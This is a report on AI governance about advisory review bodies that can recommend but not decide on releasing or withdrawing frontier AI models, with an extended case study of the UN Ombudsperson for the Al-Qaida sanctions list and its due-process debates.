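# Independent review bodies that can advise but not decide on releasing or shutting down AI systems

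## What an advisory review body is and how to judge one

An advisory review body examines a decision and recommends an outcome, but the power to decide belongs to someone else, such as a minister, the head of an agency, a company's management or a committee of states. Such bodies review new drugs, names on UN sanctions lists and the removal of posts from social media. More recently, AI companies and governments have turned to them for decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main decisions are whether to deploy a model, which means making it available inside the company or to customers, and whether to shut one down by withdrawing it from some or all of its users.

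Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw a model, and an expert panel finds the order unjustified. Or suppose a panel advises against a release, the developer goes ahead anyway, and people are harmed. If the panel can only recommend, what has its review changed for the developer that had to withdraw its model, or for the people who were harmed?

Scholars differ on how much advice can achieve without a veto behind it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while that can still alter the outcome. They write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Lang (2022), in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, takes a more favourable view after studying the UN's reviewer of terrorism sanctions, arguing that even a body that looks weak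 on paper is worth creating because skilled officeholders can strengthen it over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues also leave room for useful advice. They propose an independent body to judge what AI companies disclose about who holds control, and it too would have no power to stop anything.

In this report, the decision-maker is whoever receives the advice and has the power to decide. An override is a decision against the recommendation. The default outcome is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing after receiving the advice. A duty to respond requires the decision-maker to answer a recommendation, usually in public and with reasons, but does not require following it.

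*Title 5* of the U.S. Code (2024) defines an advisory committee as any board, panel, task force or similar group that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, except groups made up wholly of federal employees. Under the statute, the function of such committees "should be advisory only", and the official or agency involved makes the decision. In this report, "advisory review body" is a broader term that also covers single reviewers and bodies that companies or international organisations create.

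### From advice anyone can ignore to advice almost nobody can refuse

Lang argues that people overstate the divide between courts, which issue binding rulings, and panels, which only advise. In Lang's view, many arrangements are possible between the two.

The weakest review bodies give advice that the decision-maker may ignore without responding. The advice changes nothing by default, and the public may never learn that it was given. Publishing the advice, even with no other powers, makes a body slightly stronger. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called the Lagrådet gives an opinion on whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. It cannot block the bill, but its opinion appears alongside it, so a government that goes ahead despite objections does so publicly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the council as a model for AI, though as an analogy and not as evidence that publicity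 works.

An advisory body has more influence when the decision-maker must answer its advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cannot order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations. But under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board then publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. For airline safety, an annual report to Congress also lists the refusals and explains any missed deadlines. The requirement is looser for committees that advise the President. Within a year of a committee's public report, the President or a delegate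 must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. An AI developer may have replaced the model in question by then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers take on a similar duty towards outside evaluators. Developers would publish which recommendations they intend to adopt, with a plan, and report on their progress.

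A duty to respond still leaves the default alone. A stronger design reverses it, so that the advice takes effect unless the decision-maker rejects it. Silence then counts as consent, and whoever dislikes the recommendation has to act. Where the decision-maker is a group, the rules can go further and demand a special majority for rejection. Take a committee of fifteen, nine of whom dislike a recommendation:

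| Rule | Opponents needed to defeat the advice | Result with nine opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect only if all fifteen accept it | 1 | Defeated |
| Takes effect unless a simple majority rejects it | 8 | Defeated |
| Takes effect unless two-thirds reject it | 10 | Takes effect |
| Takes effect unless all fifteen reject it | 15 | Takes effect |

The advice in every row is "non-binding." In 2011, the UN adopted the rule in the bottom row, known as reverse consensus, for its Al-Qaida sanctions list. The World Trade Organization also uses it for reports in trade disputes, and Lang describes their adoption as effectively automatic.

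A special majority requires a group that votes, so the device does not transfer directly to an agency head or a chief executive who decides alone. A company could imitate it voluntarily, for instance by letting only its full board overturn a panel's advice. A second problem is that a default favors whoever is content with the status quo. If a decision-maker can do nothing without consequence, a model that the panel recommends restoring stays offline and its developer cannot offer it, while a model that the panel recommends withdrawing stays in use and its users remain exposed.

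Binding power does not guarantee effective oversight either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Fair treatment for one party, answers for everyone else

The developer and the injured people have different claims on the decision-maker. Due process is fair procedure for the party subject to the decision: notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial reviewer and an effective remedy, meaning one that can actually end or correct a wrongful decision. Accountability extends to a wider public. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as an arrangement in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement,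 and the actor may face consequences.

Consequences are the part of accountability that advisory bodies most often lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues call explanation without consequences "answerability" and reserve "accountability" for cases where the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction. Openness alone does not supply those consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold the organisation to account. An AI company that publishes long safety reports may show much of the virtue even though no forum can hold it to account.

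A review can provide due process or accountability without the other. A panel might hear a developer's case in private and get its model restored without the public ever learning why the government acted. A legislature might question the responsible official for days while the model stays offline.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, found that as of April 2026 AI companies did not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum, and the people affected had no way to contest a deployment. It also held that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, but in June the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two. That gives developers, too, a reason to care about fair procedure.

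For a checklist of what fair procedure contains, sanctions law is a good place to look, since the UN Security Council freezes the assets and bans the travel of named individuals and has spent two decades arguing about how they may object. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, divide the elements between the decision to put someone on a list and the decision to take them off, known as delisting. The listing stage requires:

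- clear and precise criteria for who belongs on the list
- a sufficiently detailed statement of the reasons
- clear standards of evidence or documentation
- notification of the person listed
- access to the body that did the listing
- periodic reassessment by that body

The delisting stage requires:

- access to a separate reviewer, independent of the body that did the listing
- a fair hearing
- an impartial review of the facts said to justify keeping the person on the list
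- independent review
- a binding decision
- periodic review of the whole list by the independent reviewer

An advisory body fails one of these requirements by definition, because its decisions are not binding. But Biersteker and van den Herik accept that different settings can meet the requirements in different ways, and that a recommendation the decision-maker never overrides can be an effective remedy in practice, though not in law.

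The two lists also depend on each other. A fair hearing, they note, requires clear criteria, adequate reasons, standards of evidence and access to legal help. If the first decision lacked any of these, a later reviewer has to work with the gaps. Even a good panel could do little for an AI developer ordered to withdraw a system if the order cited no criteria and gave no reasons, because neither side would know what there was to rebut.

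### Why follow advice one could refuse?

One reason is that the decision-maker may learn new facts from the reviewer, or better reasoning about the facts. This works best when the decision-maker is unsure and trusts the reviewer's competence. It works badly when the decision-maker believes it has better information than the reviewer, as intelligence agencies tend to, and as AI developers might when outsiders test their models.

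Another is that decision-makers hurt their reputation if others see them overrule an independent expert they appointed for exactly this purpose. The consequences can be more serious if a court or regulator is ready to step in after a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related point from the theory of regulation, that a warning has little force if the recipient knows an order will never follow.

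Or refusal may be hard because the rules require votes that opponents of the advice cannot assemble. Lang, who interviewed former UN ombudspersons and diplomats, weighed all three explanations in the UN case. He doubted that the reviewer's reports had persuaded most states, gave some weight to reputation, and thought the voting rule mattered most. His judgement concerns one unusual body and rests partly on the recollections of people who had a stake in it, but it suggests caution about designs that rely on the quality of the advice alone.

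How often a decision-maker accepts advice is, by itself, a poor measure of a review body's success. Suppose a company panel reviews 100 planned releases, endorses 95 and objects to five, and the company goes ahead with all 100. The acceptance rate is 95 per cent, but the panel has not stopped a single release. Lang raises the same problem with treaties, where high compliance may only mean that states promised what they would have done anyway. A reviewer can also achieve a high acceptance rate by deferring to the decision-maker, perhaps just by dropping recommendations it expects to be rejected.

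Recommendations can also be accepted without being carried out. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, has a committee that reviews complaints against member states. In a sample of nineteen cases that Lang cites, the members' joint meeting adopted the committee's recommendations seventeen times, but the states at fault then recorded some degree of implementation in only eight of those seventeen. Adoption did not make the recommendations binding, so members gave up very little by voting for them. For AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a better measure, the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. This number is harder to collect because it requires a record of what the decision-maker intended before the advice arrived.

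### Five questions to put to every case

1. What happens by default? If the decision-maker does nothing with the advice, either the developer or the public has to live with the result, and it matters which.

2. What does refusal cost? The price may be a written answer, a vote that opponents cannot win, a lawsuit, a bad week in the press, or nothing.

3. What may the reviewer see? A reviewer who reads only what the decision-maker chooses to hand over will struggle to correct it. Charnock and colleagues would have developers grant outside evaluators whatever further information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and tell them the reason.

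4. Who learns of the advice? Reputation can do no work if the report stays in a drawer, and the party affected cannot rely on a finding it has never read. Control over the text matters as well as publication. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

5. Who can remove the reviewer? Rosenbacke and colleagues put this bluntly, asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They point to the American space agency NASA, which gives the checking of safety-critical software to a separate team with separate managers and a separate budget, on the view that one kind of independence is not enough.

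## The UN Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida and ISIL sanctions list

Since 2010, people on the UN Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list have been able to take their case to an independent reviewer, the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson investigates the case and recommends whether to remove the person from the list, but a committee of states makes the decision. The committee may lawfully reject a recommendation to remove someone, but Biersteker and van den Herik report that it never has. This is odd because the diplomats on the committee believed that the great majority of the names belonged on the list.

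### Life on the list

The UN Security Council created the sanctions in 1999, through Resolution 1267, to target the Taliban. It soon extended them to Al-Qaida and later to ISIL (also known as Islamic State or Da'esh). A committee of diplomats from the Council's fifteen members keeps the list. Once the committee adds a name, every UN member state must enforce an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The freeze covers the accounts people use to receive their salary and pay their rent. More than 600 people and organisations have been subject to these measures, according to the Asser Institute's *Fifteen years of review* (2025).

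The Security Council classes the sanctions as preventive, so it can list a person without proof of a crime. The person only has to be "associated with" Al-Qaida or ISIL, a phrase broad enough to cover both a bomb-maker and someone who donated to a charity linked to either group.

The first individual on the list was Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, in April 2000. A senior UN official told Biersteker and van den Herik that nobody thought about individual rights at first, since everyone assumed the targets would be political figures. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States submitted many names, some with barely enough detail to identify the person, and the committee approved most of them with little scrutiny. A name went on the list unless a member objected, and members had little reason to offend another state over a terrorism suspect. The people listed got no warning, no hearing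 and no reasons. By Lang's count, the committee added 266 people and removed twelve between 2001 and 2008.

At first the list had no procedure for removing names. From 2002 a listed person could ask their government to raise the matter with the state that had proposed the listing, but this did not help anyone whose government was hostile or indifferent. In 2006 the UN set up an office called the Focal Point, which passed requests on to the committee without judging them.

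### How a European court case produced an ombudsperson

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001. Listed people have no standing before the Security Council, so Kadi went to the European courts to challenge the EU regulation that implemented the UN sanctions. He lost in 2005 because the UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions and puts that duty ahead of their obligations under other treaties. The EU's highest court reversed that result on appeal in 2008. It found that the regulation violated fundamental rights and gave the European Commission three months to fix the faults before the annulment took effect. The EU supplied some more information about the case against Kadi and listed him again.

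The ruling did not bind the Security Council, but it left European governments with conflicting obligations. The UN required them to freeze Kadi's money, and their own court had told them they could not do it this way. Diplomats worried that Al-Qaida would move funds through Europe and that courts elsewhere would rule the same way.

Denmark first proposed an ombudsperson, one of several ideas that a group of mostly European states had been promoting. Britain and France took it up because the court's ruling in Kadi bound them. China, Russia and the United States at first regarded the ruling as Europe's problem. Inside the US government, the State Department wanted the new office to repair the sanctions' reputation. The Treasury was confident that the names the United States had submitted belonged on the list, did not want the extra work, and doubted that anything short of a court would satisfy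 European judges. The State Department won the argument and wrote the procedure from scratch. The Global Policy Forum describes the result as the smallest credible reform that permanent members angry at the courts would accept.

Resolution 1904, which the Council adopted unanimously on 17 December 2009, created the office but let it offer only "observations". Delisting still needed the consent of all fifteen committee members, so any one of them could block it.

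The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, started work in July 2010. American officials had expected her to favour delisting only very rarely, but she favoured it in seventeen of her first twenty reports. The office did not satisfy the courts. Britain's Supreme Court observed within weeks of the resolution that listed people still had no effective judicial remedy, and an EU court soon said much the same in Kadi's second case.

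The Security Council still refused to be bound by the Ombudsperson. As a compromise, Resolution 1989 of 2011, which built on proposals from Prost, turned the Ombudsperson's observations into recommendations. It also put any recommendation to delist under reverse consensus, so that only a unanimous committee could reject it.

Russia had proposed most of the Taliban names and agreed to the stronger review procedure only on the condition that it not apply to them. The Council therefore moved the Taliban to a separate list. People on that list lost access to the Ombudsperson on the same day that the much stronger procedure took effect for people on the Al-Qaida list.

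### One petition from start to finish

Yassine Chekkouri came off the list in August 2024. The Ombudsperson's report on him is confidential, but Richard Malanjum, who held the office at the time, gives the date of each stage of the case in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2024).

**Admission.** A petition can be a short email in which the person says who they are and why they should come off the list, but it must address the listing criteria. In 2016 the Office of the Ombudsperson asked one petitioner for more information because the request had not done so. Anyone who applies a second time must provide new information. Chekkouri's petition went to the committee on 23 June 2023.

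The Ombudsperson then gathers information by writing to the state that proposed the listing, the states where the person lives and holds nationality, the committee's members and the UN's team of sanctions experts. This stage lasts four months unless the Ombudsperson extends it, and can be shorter if the states behind the listing do not oppose the delisting request. In Chekkouri's case it took six months. In his case and another that finished in the same half-year, seven states never answered.

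In the dialogue stage that follows, the Ombudsperson meets the petitioner, usually in person, for anything from a few hours to two days. A lawyer and a translator normally attend. The Ombudsperson describes the allegations and asks questions. Lang points out that a petitioner may have to explain a telephone call from fifteen years ago without seeing the transcript, and that for many petitioners this meeting is the only time they meet a representative of the system that sanctioned them. Malanjum considers these interviews critical for judging whether a petitioner is credible. Chekkouri's dialogue stage took four months.

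**Report and recommendation.** On 23 April 2024 Malanjum submitted what the UN calls a comprehensive report. These reports are twenty to fifty pages long and read much like a court judgment. They set out the facts, the standard of proof, the reasoning and a recommendation to delist or to keep the listing.

Malanjum presented the report to the committee on 21 June. When the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the name comes off automatically unless the committee rejects the recommendation within 60 days. The committee recorded Chekkouri's delisting on 23 August, 63 days after the presentation. Two weeks later he received a copy of the report with the sensitive passages blacked out.

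Lionel Dumont, the next person to succeed, came off the list exactly 60 days after Malanjum presented his report. In the three cases from the same period where the committee kept the petitioner listed, it decided on the day of the presentation. These dates suggest that states use the deadline to avoid voting for delistings they dislike. A government can say nothing until the 60 days pass, which is probably easier to explain at home.

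### Getting evidence without the power to demand it

The Ombudsperson has to decide whether there is "sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing". Prost devised this standard, which is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and allows for intelligence material that a criminal court might exclude. Suspicion alone does not meet it, and Prost made clear early on that she would disregard an allegation if the state gave her nothing to support it. This surprised some governments, which had assumed a general assurance would be enough.

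Resolution 1989 asks states to give the Ombudsperson relevant information, including confidential information "where appropriate", but does not require them to. They can ignore a letter, hold back material that helps the petitioner, or mislead the Ombudsperson without consequence. Prost acknowledged her dependence on states in one of her first reports, summarised in UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011). Successive Ombudspersons have partly addressed the problem by visiting capitals, meeting security officials and signing 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information.

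The Ombudsperson reviews a listing de novo, which means assessing whether it is justified today, regardless of whether it was justified when the committee made it.

Suppose a government had a man listed in 2003 because he was moving money for Al-Qaida. In 2020 he petitions for removal, says he cut all ties in 2009, and gives a consistent account of his life since. The government replies that it has no new information, so the original grounds still stand. That reply might be enough if the Ombudsperson were reviewing the 2003 decision, but under de novo review it doesn't answer the man's account of the last eleven years. The Ombudsperson may well find no reasonable and credible basis for listing him now, in which case he will come off the list under the reverse consensus rule. To keep him listed, the government would probably need more recent information that it is willing to share.

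Malanjum wrote in 2024 that once a petitioner has given their side, the states concerned need to counter it and defend the listing. He said they should go beyond the published summary of reasons, or at least explain why it still holds. He also accepted that a petitioner's evidence might show that the available information never established a link with Al-Qaida. Even then, he would not be ruling on the original decision, because he does not assume that he has seen everything the committee saw.

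The pressure gives a state that wants to keep someone listed a reason to hand over damaging material, but no reason to hand over a document that would clear him. The petitioner also can't just wait for governments to fail to make their case, since in practice he has to persuade the Ombudsperson that he has no ties to Al-Qaida or ISIL. In the half-year covered by Malanjum's 2024 report, states sent in seventeen submissions containing information. Some of the states behind the listings gave detailed evidence, while others gave only their opinion.

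De novo review also has a diplomatic advantage, because a government can accept that someone is no longer a threat without admitting that it was ever wrong about him. Lang thinks the Council would never have tolerated any other kind of review. The disadvantage is that people who should never have been on the list get their bank accounts back, but receive no compensation and no finding that anyone wronged them.

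### Twelve votes against three

The committee has come closest to rejecting a recommendation in the case of Saad al-Faqih, a former professor of medicine and outspoken critic of the Saudi government, whom the Ombudsperson recommended delisting. Saudi Arabia campaigned hard against the delisting, with calls to the British prime minister and the German foreign minister. According to Lang's interviews, many of the governments that gave way did not think al-Faqih belonged on the list but did not want to fall out with the Saudis.

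Twelve of the fifteen members, including all five permanent members of the Council, voted to keep him listed. Germany, Guatemala and South Africa voted to follow the recommendation. The same twelve votes would have had different effects under different rules:

| Rule | Opponents needed to keep him listed | Result with twelve opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1904 (2009): every member must agree to delist | 1 | Stays listed |
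| Ordinary vote of the full Council on whether to delist | 7, or a single permanent member | Stays listed |
| Resolution 1989 (2011): every member must agree to reject the recommendation | 15 | Delisted |

In the middle row, a Security Council decision takes nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. A proposal to delist al-Faqih would have failed on both counts, with three votes in favour and all five permanent members against. Under the 2009 rule, an objection from any one of the twelve opposing members would have kept him on the list. Under reverse consensus, keeping him listed required all fifteen members, so he was removed.

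Opponents of a recommendation rarely manage to overturn it because they need the agreement of every Council member, and the members want different things. Saudi Arabia's allies saw the case as being about Saudi Arabia, while some other states wanted to keep the Ombudsperson's office credible, whoever the petitioner was.

### The route nobody has taken

The twelve could still have defeated the recommendation, because Resolution 1989 provides a second way to do so. If any committee member asks, the chair must refer the case to the full Security Council, which votes under its ordinary rules (middle row of the table).

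The drafters deliberately framed that vote as a decision on whether to remove the name, so that any permanent member wanting to keep someone listed could veto the removal. If the Council voted instead on whether to keep the name, a veto would remove it. The United States and Russia would not have accepted the resolution without this safeguard. American negotiators imagined a case in which an Ombudsperson recommended removing Osama bin Laden from the list and the United States could not prevent it.

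In law, any permanent member can defeat any recommendation on its own, but no state has ever referred one to the Council. In al-Faqih's case some members wanted to, and State Department officials dissuaded them, although the United States had voted to keep him listed. Time on the Council's agenda is scarce, and it is hard to justify spending it on one person's case. Supporters of the Ombudsperson also called a referral the "nuclear option", because it would have discredited the committee and perhaps ended the office. Kadi's second case was still before the European courts, and a highly visible override would have given his lawyers an excellent argument.

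Lang does not claim this restraint is guaranteed. He thinks Saudi Arabia would certainly have used a veto if it had held a permanent seat, and that a permanent member with as much at stake would do the same.

### Off one list and onto another

The case of Ali Ahmed Nur Jim'ale, a Somali businessman, shows another way to get around a recommendation. States accused him of financing Al-Shabaab, an Al-Qaida offshoot in Somalia. The Ombudsperson found that the information did not justify keeping him on the Al-Qaida list. Some committee members strongly disagreed, but the committee followed the recommendation and removed him.

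The UN immediately put him on its sanctions list for Somalia and Eritrea, for the same alleged conduct. The Ombudsperson has no authority over that list. US diplomats described the move to Lang as "our clever little way of getting around a very tricky problem". They also argued that he had always belonged on the Somalia list, which is possible, given what he was accused of. Even so, the new listing relied on information that had already failed one review, and no independent body would review it again.

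Jim'ale's case counts as a success in the statistics because the Ombudsperson recommended delisting him and the committee did so. But he was still on a second list, and a binding order to remove him from the first would not have changed that.

### The figures, and what has changed since 2022

By September 2022 the Ombudsperson had recommended delisting in 63 of 86 completed petitions from individuals (73 per cent) and in all six from organisations. The committee had not overruled any of these recommendations. Cases took an average of 10.6 months from start to decision, including about seven months before the recommendation.

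Malanjum's report to the Council for the half-year to March 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (2025), gives the most recent full totals. The office had accepted 112 petitions since it opened. Of the 105 that had completed the procedure, 72 were granted and 33 refused. At least one more person has been delisted since then, on 9 June 2025, after an Ombudsperson review (UN Security Council, 2025).

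| | Lang, to September 2022 | Malanjum, to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions decided | 92 | 105 |
| Delisting recommended or granted | 69 (75%) | 72 (69%) |
| Average time to a decision | 10.6 months | about 13 months (five most recent decisions) |

The overall success rate has fallen only slightly, but the rate for newer cases has fallen sharply. The two counts may not use quite the same categories, but if they are roughly comparable, the committee decided about thirteen petitions between the first and the second and granted three or four. Two of the five most recent decisions in Malanjum's 2025 report and the previous one favored the petitioner.

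One explanation is that the list has improved. Lang found that states now have to put far more work into a proposed listing, and that clearly mistaken listings have become rare. The people with the strongest cases may also have petitioned early. Or the reviewer may have become more cautious, which would make the perfect acceptance record less impressive. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the reports are confidential.

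Decisions are also slower. The last five took between twelve and a half and fourteen months from the day each petition went to the committee. Information gathering lasted six months in each case. Malanjum blames some of the delay on the UN's cash shortage, which has held up translations. In one case there was no money for him to travel to an interview, so the committee gave him two more months.

Only 23 per cent of the individuals ever listed had petitioned by 2022, after waiting 9.1 years on average. Some will still have had ties to Al-Qaida for part of that time. Others may not have known that the office existed, or may not have wanted to give the UN their address. New petitions have become even rarer. The total was 99 in December 2021, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), and it rose by thirteen over the next three and a quarter years.

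Most people removed from the list do not go through the Ombudsperson. Up to 2022, the committee removed 114 individuals by itself, while 63 came off through a petition to the Ombudsperson. Some removals are administrative. Several of the seven entries that the committee deleted in May 2026 belonged to people reported dead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). Others are political. In 2025, the full Council passed a resolution removing Syria's new president and his interior minister, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, a Maltese government bulletin.

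### Did the votes matter more than the arguments?

Lang considers the voting rule more important than persuasion because governments seldom seem to change their minds. Those that propose a listing nearly always keep insisting they were right. They trust their own intelligence services and know that the Ombudsperson has often seen only a fragment of what those services hold. Most recommendations pass without objection, but two or three members routinely vote against the rest. Lang concludes that several recommendations would have failed if one objection were still enough to block them.

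That seems right for al-Faqih. For the other cases the inference is weaker than it looks, because under the new rule a single vote cannot stop a delisting. A government can therefore object to please an ally, knowing that the person will be delisted anyway. Some members who objected might have kept quiet if their vote had decided the matter. Others may have stayed silent because objecting was pointless, so the lack of objections in the remaining cases does not prove that the reports convinced anyone. Comparing results before and after the change would help, but the old rule applied for only about the first year of the office's work.

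The rule also changes how many governments the Ombudsperson has to convince. Under the 2009 resolution it was all fifteen members, but since 2011 it has been enough to persuade one of them to hold out against keeping the listing. A careful report may well do that, even if the government that proposed the listing remains unconvinced. Germany, Guatemala and South Africa may have been defending the office more than al-Faqih, but a badly argued recommendation would have been much harder to defend.

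All five permanent members wanted al-Faqih to stay on the list, and any of them could have kept him there, so the voting rule cannot explain why nobody used the referral. Reverse consensus did make refusal more conspicuous. Under the old rule, a government could block a delisting with one objection in a closed committee meeting. Now it would have to take the case to the Security Council and veto the delisting there, and the permanent members decided that keeping al-Faqih listed was not worth a veto. The effects of the voting rule and reputation are hard to separate, because the rule makes an override so embarrassing.

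The United States, the Security Council's most powerful member, has also given up fairly little by accepting recommendations. It keeps its own sanctions list, which has effects well beyond its borders, so banks may still refuse to deal with someone who has been removed from the UN list. The United States might have fought the recommendations harder if the UN list had been its only tool.

The threat from the European courts has faded since al-Faqih's case, and no state has made a referral in that time. But no later case in Lang's study came close to twelve votes, so the permanent members' restraint remains untested in a comparable case without the pressure of a lawsuit.

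## Whether the Ombudsperson's review amounts to due process

The UN took Yassin Kadi off its sanctions list in October 2012, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation. Nine months later, the EU's highest court decided his second case in his favour. Although the UN's delisting procedure had worked for Kadi, the court held that it did not guarantee effective judicial protection, even with an Ombudsperson. Whether the court was right depends mostly on whether due process means what the rules guarantee or what happens in practice.

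### What the courts found missing

In January 2010, before the Ombudsperson had taken a case, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Ahmed* on the orders that the British Treasury used to freeze the assets of people on the list. One of the men, whom the judges called HAY, had been listed at another state's request. The British government thought he no longer belonged on the list, but it had tried and failed to have him removed, so it kept his assets frozen. Lord Hope agreed with a lower court that people in this position were "effectively prisoners of the state".

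HAY had no court in which to contest his listing. By six votes to one, the UK Supreme Court quashed the provision that applied the freeze to anyone the UN committee listed, but its reasoning was narrow. The Treasury had relied on a 1946 Act, and the judges held that the Act's general wording could not take away a right as basic as access to a court. Parliament could still have removed that right by saying so clearly.

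Youssef Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the committee listed him in 2001, Switzerland barred him from entering or crossing its territory, so he could rarely leave. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that, among other things, he could not get to a mosque. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the court unanimously found that Switzerland had breached his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy (ECHR Blog, 2012). Switzerland had argued that it was bound by the Security Council and could not take him off the list by itself. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Harmonisation of divergent international law obligations*, the court declined to decide whether Switzerland's duty to the Security Council or its human rights duty came first, but faulted it for failing to reconcile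 the two. The court did not assess the Ombudsperson.

Kadi's second case, known as *Kadi II*, dealt with the Ombudsperson, including the stronger powers the office had held since 2011. An advocate general, who advises the EU court, had argued that European courts could apply a lighter review because the office existed. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the judges concluded instead that their own review mattered more because the office did not provide effective judicial protection.

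The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that, in that review, the EU authority must substantiate at least one sufficient reason for the listing, and the listed person does not have to disprove the reasons given. Judges can ask for the evidence, even if it is secret. If the authority won't produce it, they decide on the material they have and disregard any reason that material doesn't support. If the evidence has to stay secret, they can consider giving the person a summary, and they must assess how far his inability to answer the evidence reduces its weight.

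In Kadi's case, the European Commission had received only the committee's summary of reasons. The case note *Commission v. Kadi* explains that most of those reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but that nobody produced evidence for them after he denied them.

| | EU courts after *Kadi II* | Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|
| If a government withholds its evidence | Judges disregard the allegation unless other material supports it | The Ombudsperson disregards it, but committee members may still hear it privately |
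| Who decides whether secrecy is justified | The judges | The government that owns the information |
| What success changes | The EU freeze ends and the UN listing stays | The UN listing ends |
| Finding about the past | The EU acted unlawfully | None |

The third row strongly favours the Ombudsperson. Kadi first sued in Europe in 2001 and won his final judgment in 2013. His petition to the Ombudsperson took ten and a half months and got the listing itself removed, though the office existed largely because he had sued.

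### Emmerson's case for an adjudicator

Ben Emmerson, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wanted to combine the Ombudsperson's reach with a court's powers. In *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (2012), he read *Nada* as requiring full review in national courts as long as the UN had no such review of its own. That duty would apply to all 47 states then in the Council of Europe, including three permanent members of the Security Council. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about the UN's Iraq list in 2013, though only by four votes to three. But Emmerson did not think national courts were enough, because the state enforcing a listing may never have seen the evidence for it or may not be allowed to reveal it.

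He praised Prost and found no reason to doubt her impartiality, but he objected to the rules. European human rights judges had held that a tribunal lacks the appearance of independence if an executive body can overturn its decisions, however rarely that body does so. Under this test, the committee's perfect record of accepting recommendations to delist makes no difference.

Emmerson therefore proposed an "Independent Designations Adjudicator" whose decisions the Council would accept as final. Some Council members argued that the UN Charter did not allow the Council to give up its powers in this way. Emmerson replied that the Council would be binding itself by its own resolution, which it could revoke at any time. This deals with the legal objection, but it would have left the adjudicator dependent on the Council's continued support.

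Some of his other complaints had little to do with who makes the final decision. Petitioners' lawyers convinced him that states had withheld material that would have helped their clients, and had justified listings with intelligence obtained by torture. Prost treated suspect intelligence with caution and looked for independent corroboration, but did not necessarily exclude it. Emmerson wanted her to exclude it wherever a real risk of torture remained after an investigation. He also thought her test, a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, was too vague. He would have required that an association with Al-Qaida be more likely than not, and that the sanctions be proportionate. The Council could have adopted any of these changes and kept the office advisory.

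### The reply from the office's defenders

In a 2012 report, Prost called the procedure "robust" and said its protections enshrined principles of fairness (quoted in Eckert, Biersteker and colleagues, *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions*, 2012). According to Lang's *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, other supporters go further and regard the office as giving protection equivalent to a court's and as the best arrangement for such a political setting. Biersteker and van den Herik credit the legal scholar Devika Hovell with the most eloquent case for adapting due process to the Security Council's political, crisis-driven work.

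If Prost had refused to consider intelligence that a criminal court would exclude, states might have stopped accepting the office. Lang adds that nobody knows how a sanctions court would do in the same position. It might provoke a backlash, and it might not free more people.

"Suited to its setting" risks coming to mean whatever the Security Council will tolerate. Biersteker and van den Herik avoid this by measuring the Ombudsperson's office against a fixed list of elements. In their comparison, the office matches a court on notification, access and a fair hearing, except that its remedy is effective in fact but not in law. But the comparison has no separate row for independence, which is where Emmerson thought the office failed.

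### Judges on short contracts

The UN employs the Ombudsperson as an outside consultant, on contracts that Lang found ran from one to twelve months. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who pays a supervisor's pension, but these contracts include no pension, health insurance or sick leave. The Ombudsperson also needs approval for work expenses and travel. The office's staff belong to the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, which acts as the Security Council's secretariat, so they report to the institution whose decisions they help to review.

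The office also has an expiry date. Until recently the Council had to renew it every eighteen months, and any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing the renewal. If the mandate had no end date, the Council would need a new resolution to abolish the office, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Emmerson's proposed minimum of three years would have made renewal votes less frequent, but a single veto could still have ended the office.

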